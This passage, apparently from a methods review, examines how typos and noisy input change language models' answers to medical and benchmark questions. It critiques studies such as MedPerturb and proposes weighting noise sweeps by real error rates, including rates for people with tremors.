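The number of patients is small for such a comparison. Clinicians' answers were available for 80 per cent of the cancer cases and 60 per cent of the Reddit questions, or about 137 messages. If half came from women, 7 per cent is about five messages. Using four models and three runs per message makes the answers more reliable but doesn't add patients. The women may also have asked about different illnesses than the men.

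Gourabathina and colleagues used a program to generate typos and extra spaces, which were meant to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology. Their study doesn't compare real messages from these patients with messages from others, so it shows that such errors can change a model's advice, but not how much worse the advice is for the people who make them. They plan to use natural human variations in later work.

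They also gave the models 1,333 diagnostic cases, mostly from medical exams, as a written description or in several conversational forms. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the form. Averaged over all the edits, accuracy fell by 7.5 points with the written description and 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, although the paper says that conversation amplifies the problem. In the written version, very different edits had similar effects, from a drop of 5.2 points for exclamation marks to 8.7 for extra spaces. The models may be that brittle, or, as with GPT-5 in *Brittlebench*, the clean run may have differed from the edited runs in some other way.

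### Whether people would change their advice too

A model's change of advice is more worrying if a clinician would have given the same advice for both versions of the text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models with 36 medical students and concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students. The dataset has no versions with typos or extra spaces, so it can't show whether those errors would have affected the students.

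The measure in *MedPerturb*, mutual information, is also a problem. It is high when the answer to the original message is a good guide to the answer to the edited one, but low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A student who recommends home care to half the patients and changes one answer in ten after an edit would score 0.53 bits. A model that recommends it to 2 per cent of patients and never changes its answer would score only 0.14 bits. The models in *MedPerturb* recommended home care very rarely, so they could have scored low without changing their advice more often than the students did. A measure that is easier to interpret would be the share of answers that changed after an edit, compared with the share that change when the same reader sees the same message twice.

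### Weighting a sweep by real frequencies

A sweep gives the loss at each noise rate, and measurements of typing can show how often each rate occurs. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the average loss in use:

*expected loss = sum over all rates of (share of messages at that rate × loss at that rate).*

The following numbers are invented:

| Words with errors | Share of messages | Loss of accuracy | Contribution to the average |
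|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 70% | 0 points | 0 |
| About 5% | 20% | 1 point | 0.20 |
| About 10% | 8% | 3 points | 0.24 |
| About 30% | 2% | 10 points | 0.20 |
| All messages | 100% | | 0.64 |

The 10-point loss adds only 0.2 points to the average because it affects one message in fifty. Suppose that people with a hand tremor write 4 per cent of all messages. Of their messages, 40 per cent fall in the 30 per cent row, 20 per cent in the 10 per cent row and 10 per cent in the 5 per cent row, while the rest have almost no errors. Their average loss is 4.7 points, ten times the 0.47-point average for everyone else. A repair that halved the loss at the highest rate would raise accuracy by 2 points for people with a tremor but by only 0.1 points overall, so a developer might not think it worth making.

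The average and the result for each group therefore need separate weights. To set them, a tester has to know how error rates vary within each group. Volunteers could provide this data by sharing their messages and saying whether they have a disability or are writing in a second language.

In the French benchmark, keyboard slips lowered scores by 1.2 points when they affected 5 per cent of words and by 2.4 points at 10 per cent, so the loss is roughly proportional to the error rate. If the loss is proportional, its average depends only on the average error rate, however unevenly the errors fall. The copying tests found average rates of at most about 5.7 per cent of words on desktop keyboards and 11.2 per cent on mobile devices, which would mean average losses of up to about 1.4 and 2.7 points.

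This estimate combines English typing with French multiple-choice questions and six models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it shows how the method works and is not a forecast for current chatbots. It also depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve flattens, as MULTYPO's does at high rates, unevenly spread errors do less harm on average than the same number spread evenly. If a model handles light noise but then suddenly fails as noise increases, an uneven spread can do more harm.

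### Checking the prediction against real use

A weighted sweep would still predict only wrong answers to single questions, but a chat can continue after the first reply. If a model asks what "nutse" means, the user can explain in a few seconds, losing a little time but still able to get a correct answer. About 41 per cent of the conversations in WildChat have more than one exchange. To predict the effect of noise in such conversations, a test would have to let the model ask, give it the user's reply, and measure both the final answer and the extra effort.

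The sweeps by Zhao and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues measure accuracy on benchmark questions, not failures in a deployed product, so a loss of two points in a sweep may not mean two more failures per hundred messages in use.

Research on simulated users also suggests that realism is worth checking. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants in conversations with simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to play a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 51 per cent of comparisons. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real WildChat messages won 58 per cent. On a separate benchmark, the advantage of the realistic simulator was largest in creative writing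 and not significant in mathematics and coding. The experiment concerns training, not noise, but it shows that a plausible imitation of users can give a misleading picture of how an assistant will do with real ones.

A tester could check a sweep by removing real errors instead of adding artificial ones. People would correct only the typing errors in real messages, and the tester would give the model both versions. The difference in performance would show the effect of real errors at their real rates, which the tester could compare with the sweep's prediction. Comparing messages that have typos with other messages that don't would be less reliable, because people in a hurry may also ask different questions or leave out more details.

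The choice of messages also affects how much noise a dataset contains. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies failures in 100,000 English WildChat transcripts. Before sampling, it excluded conversations that the model immediately refused, generally because of invalid input, and messages too ambiguous to categorize. That suits its purpose, but some of those messages may be unclear because they were badly typed, and a study of noise would have to keep them.
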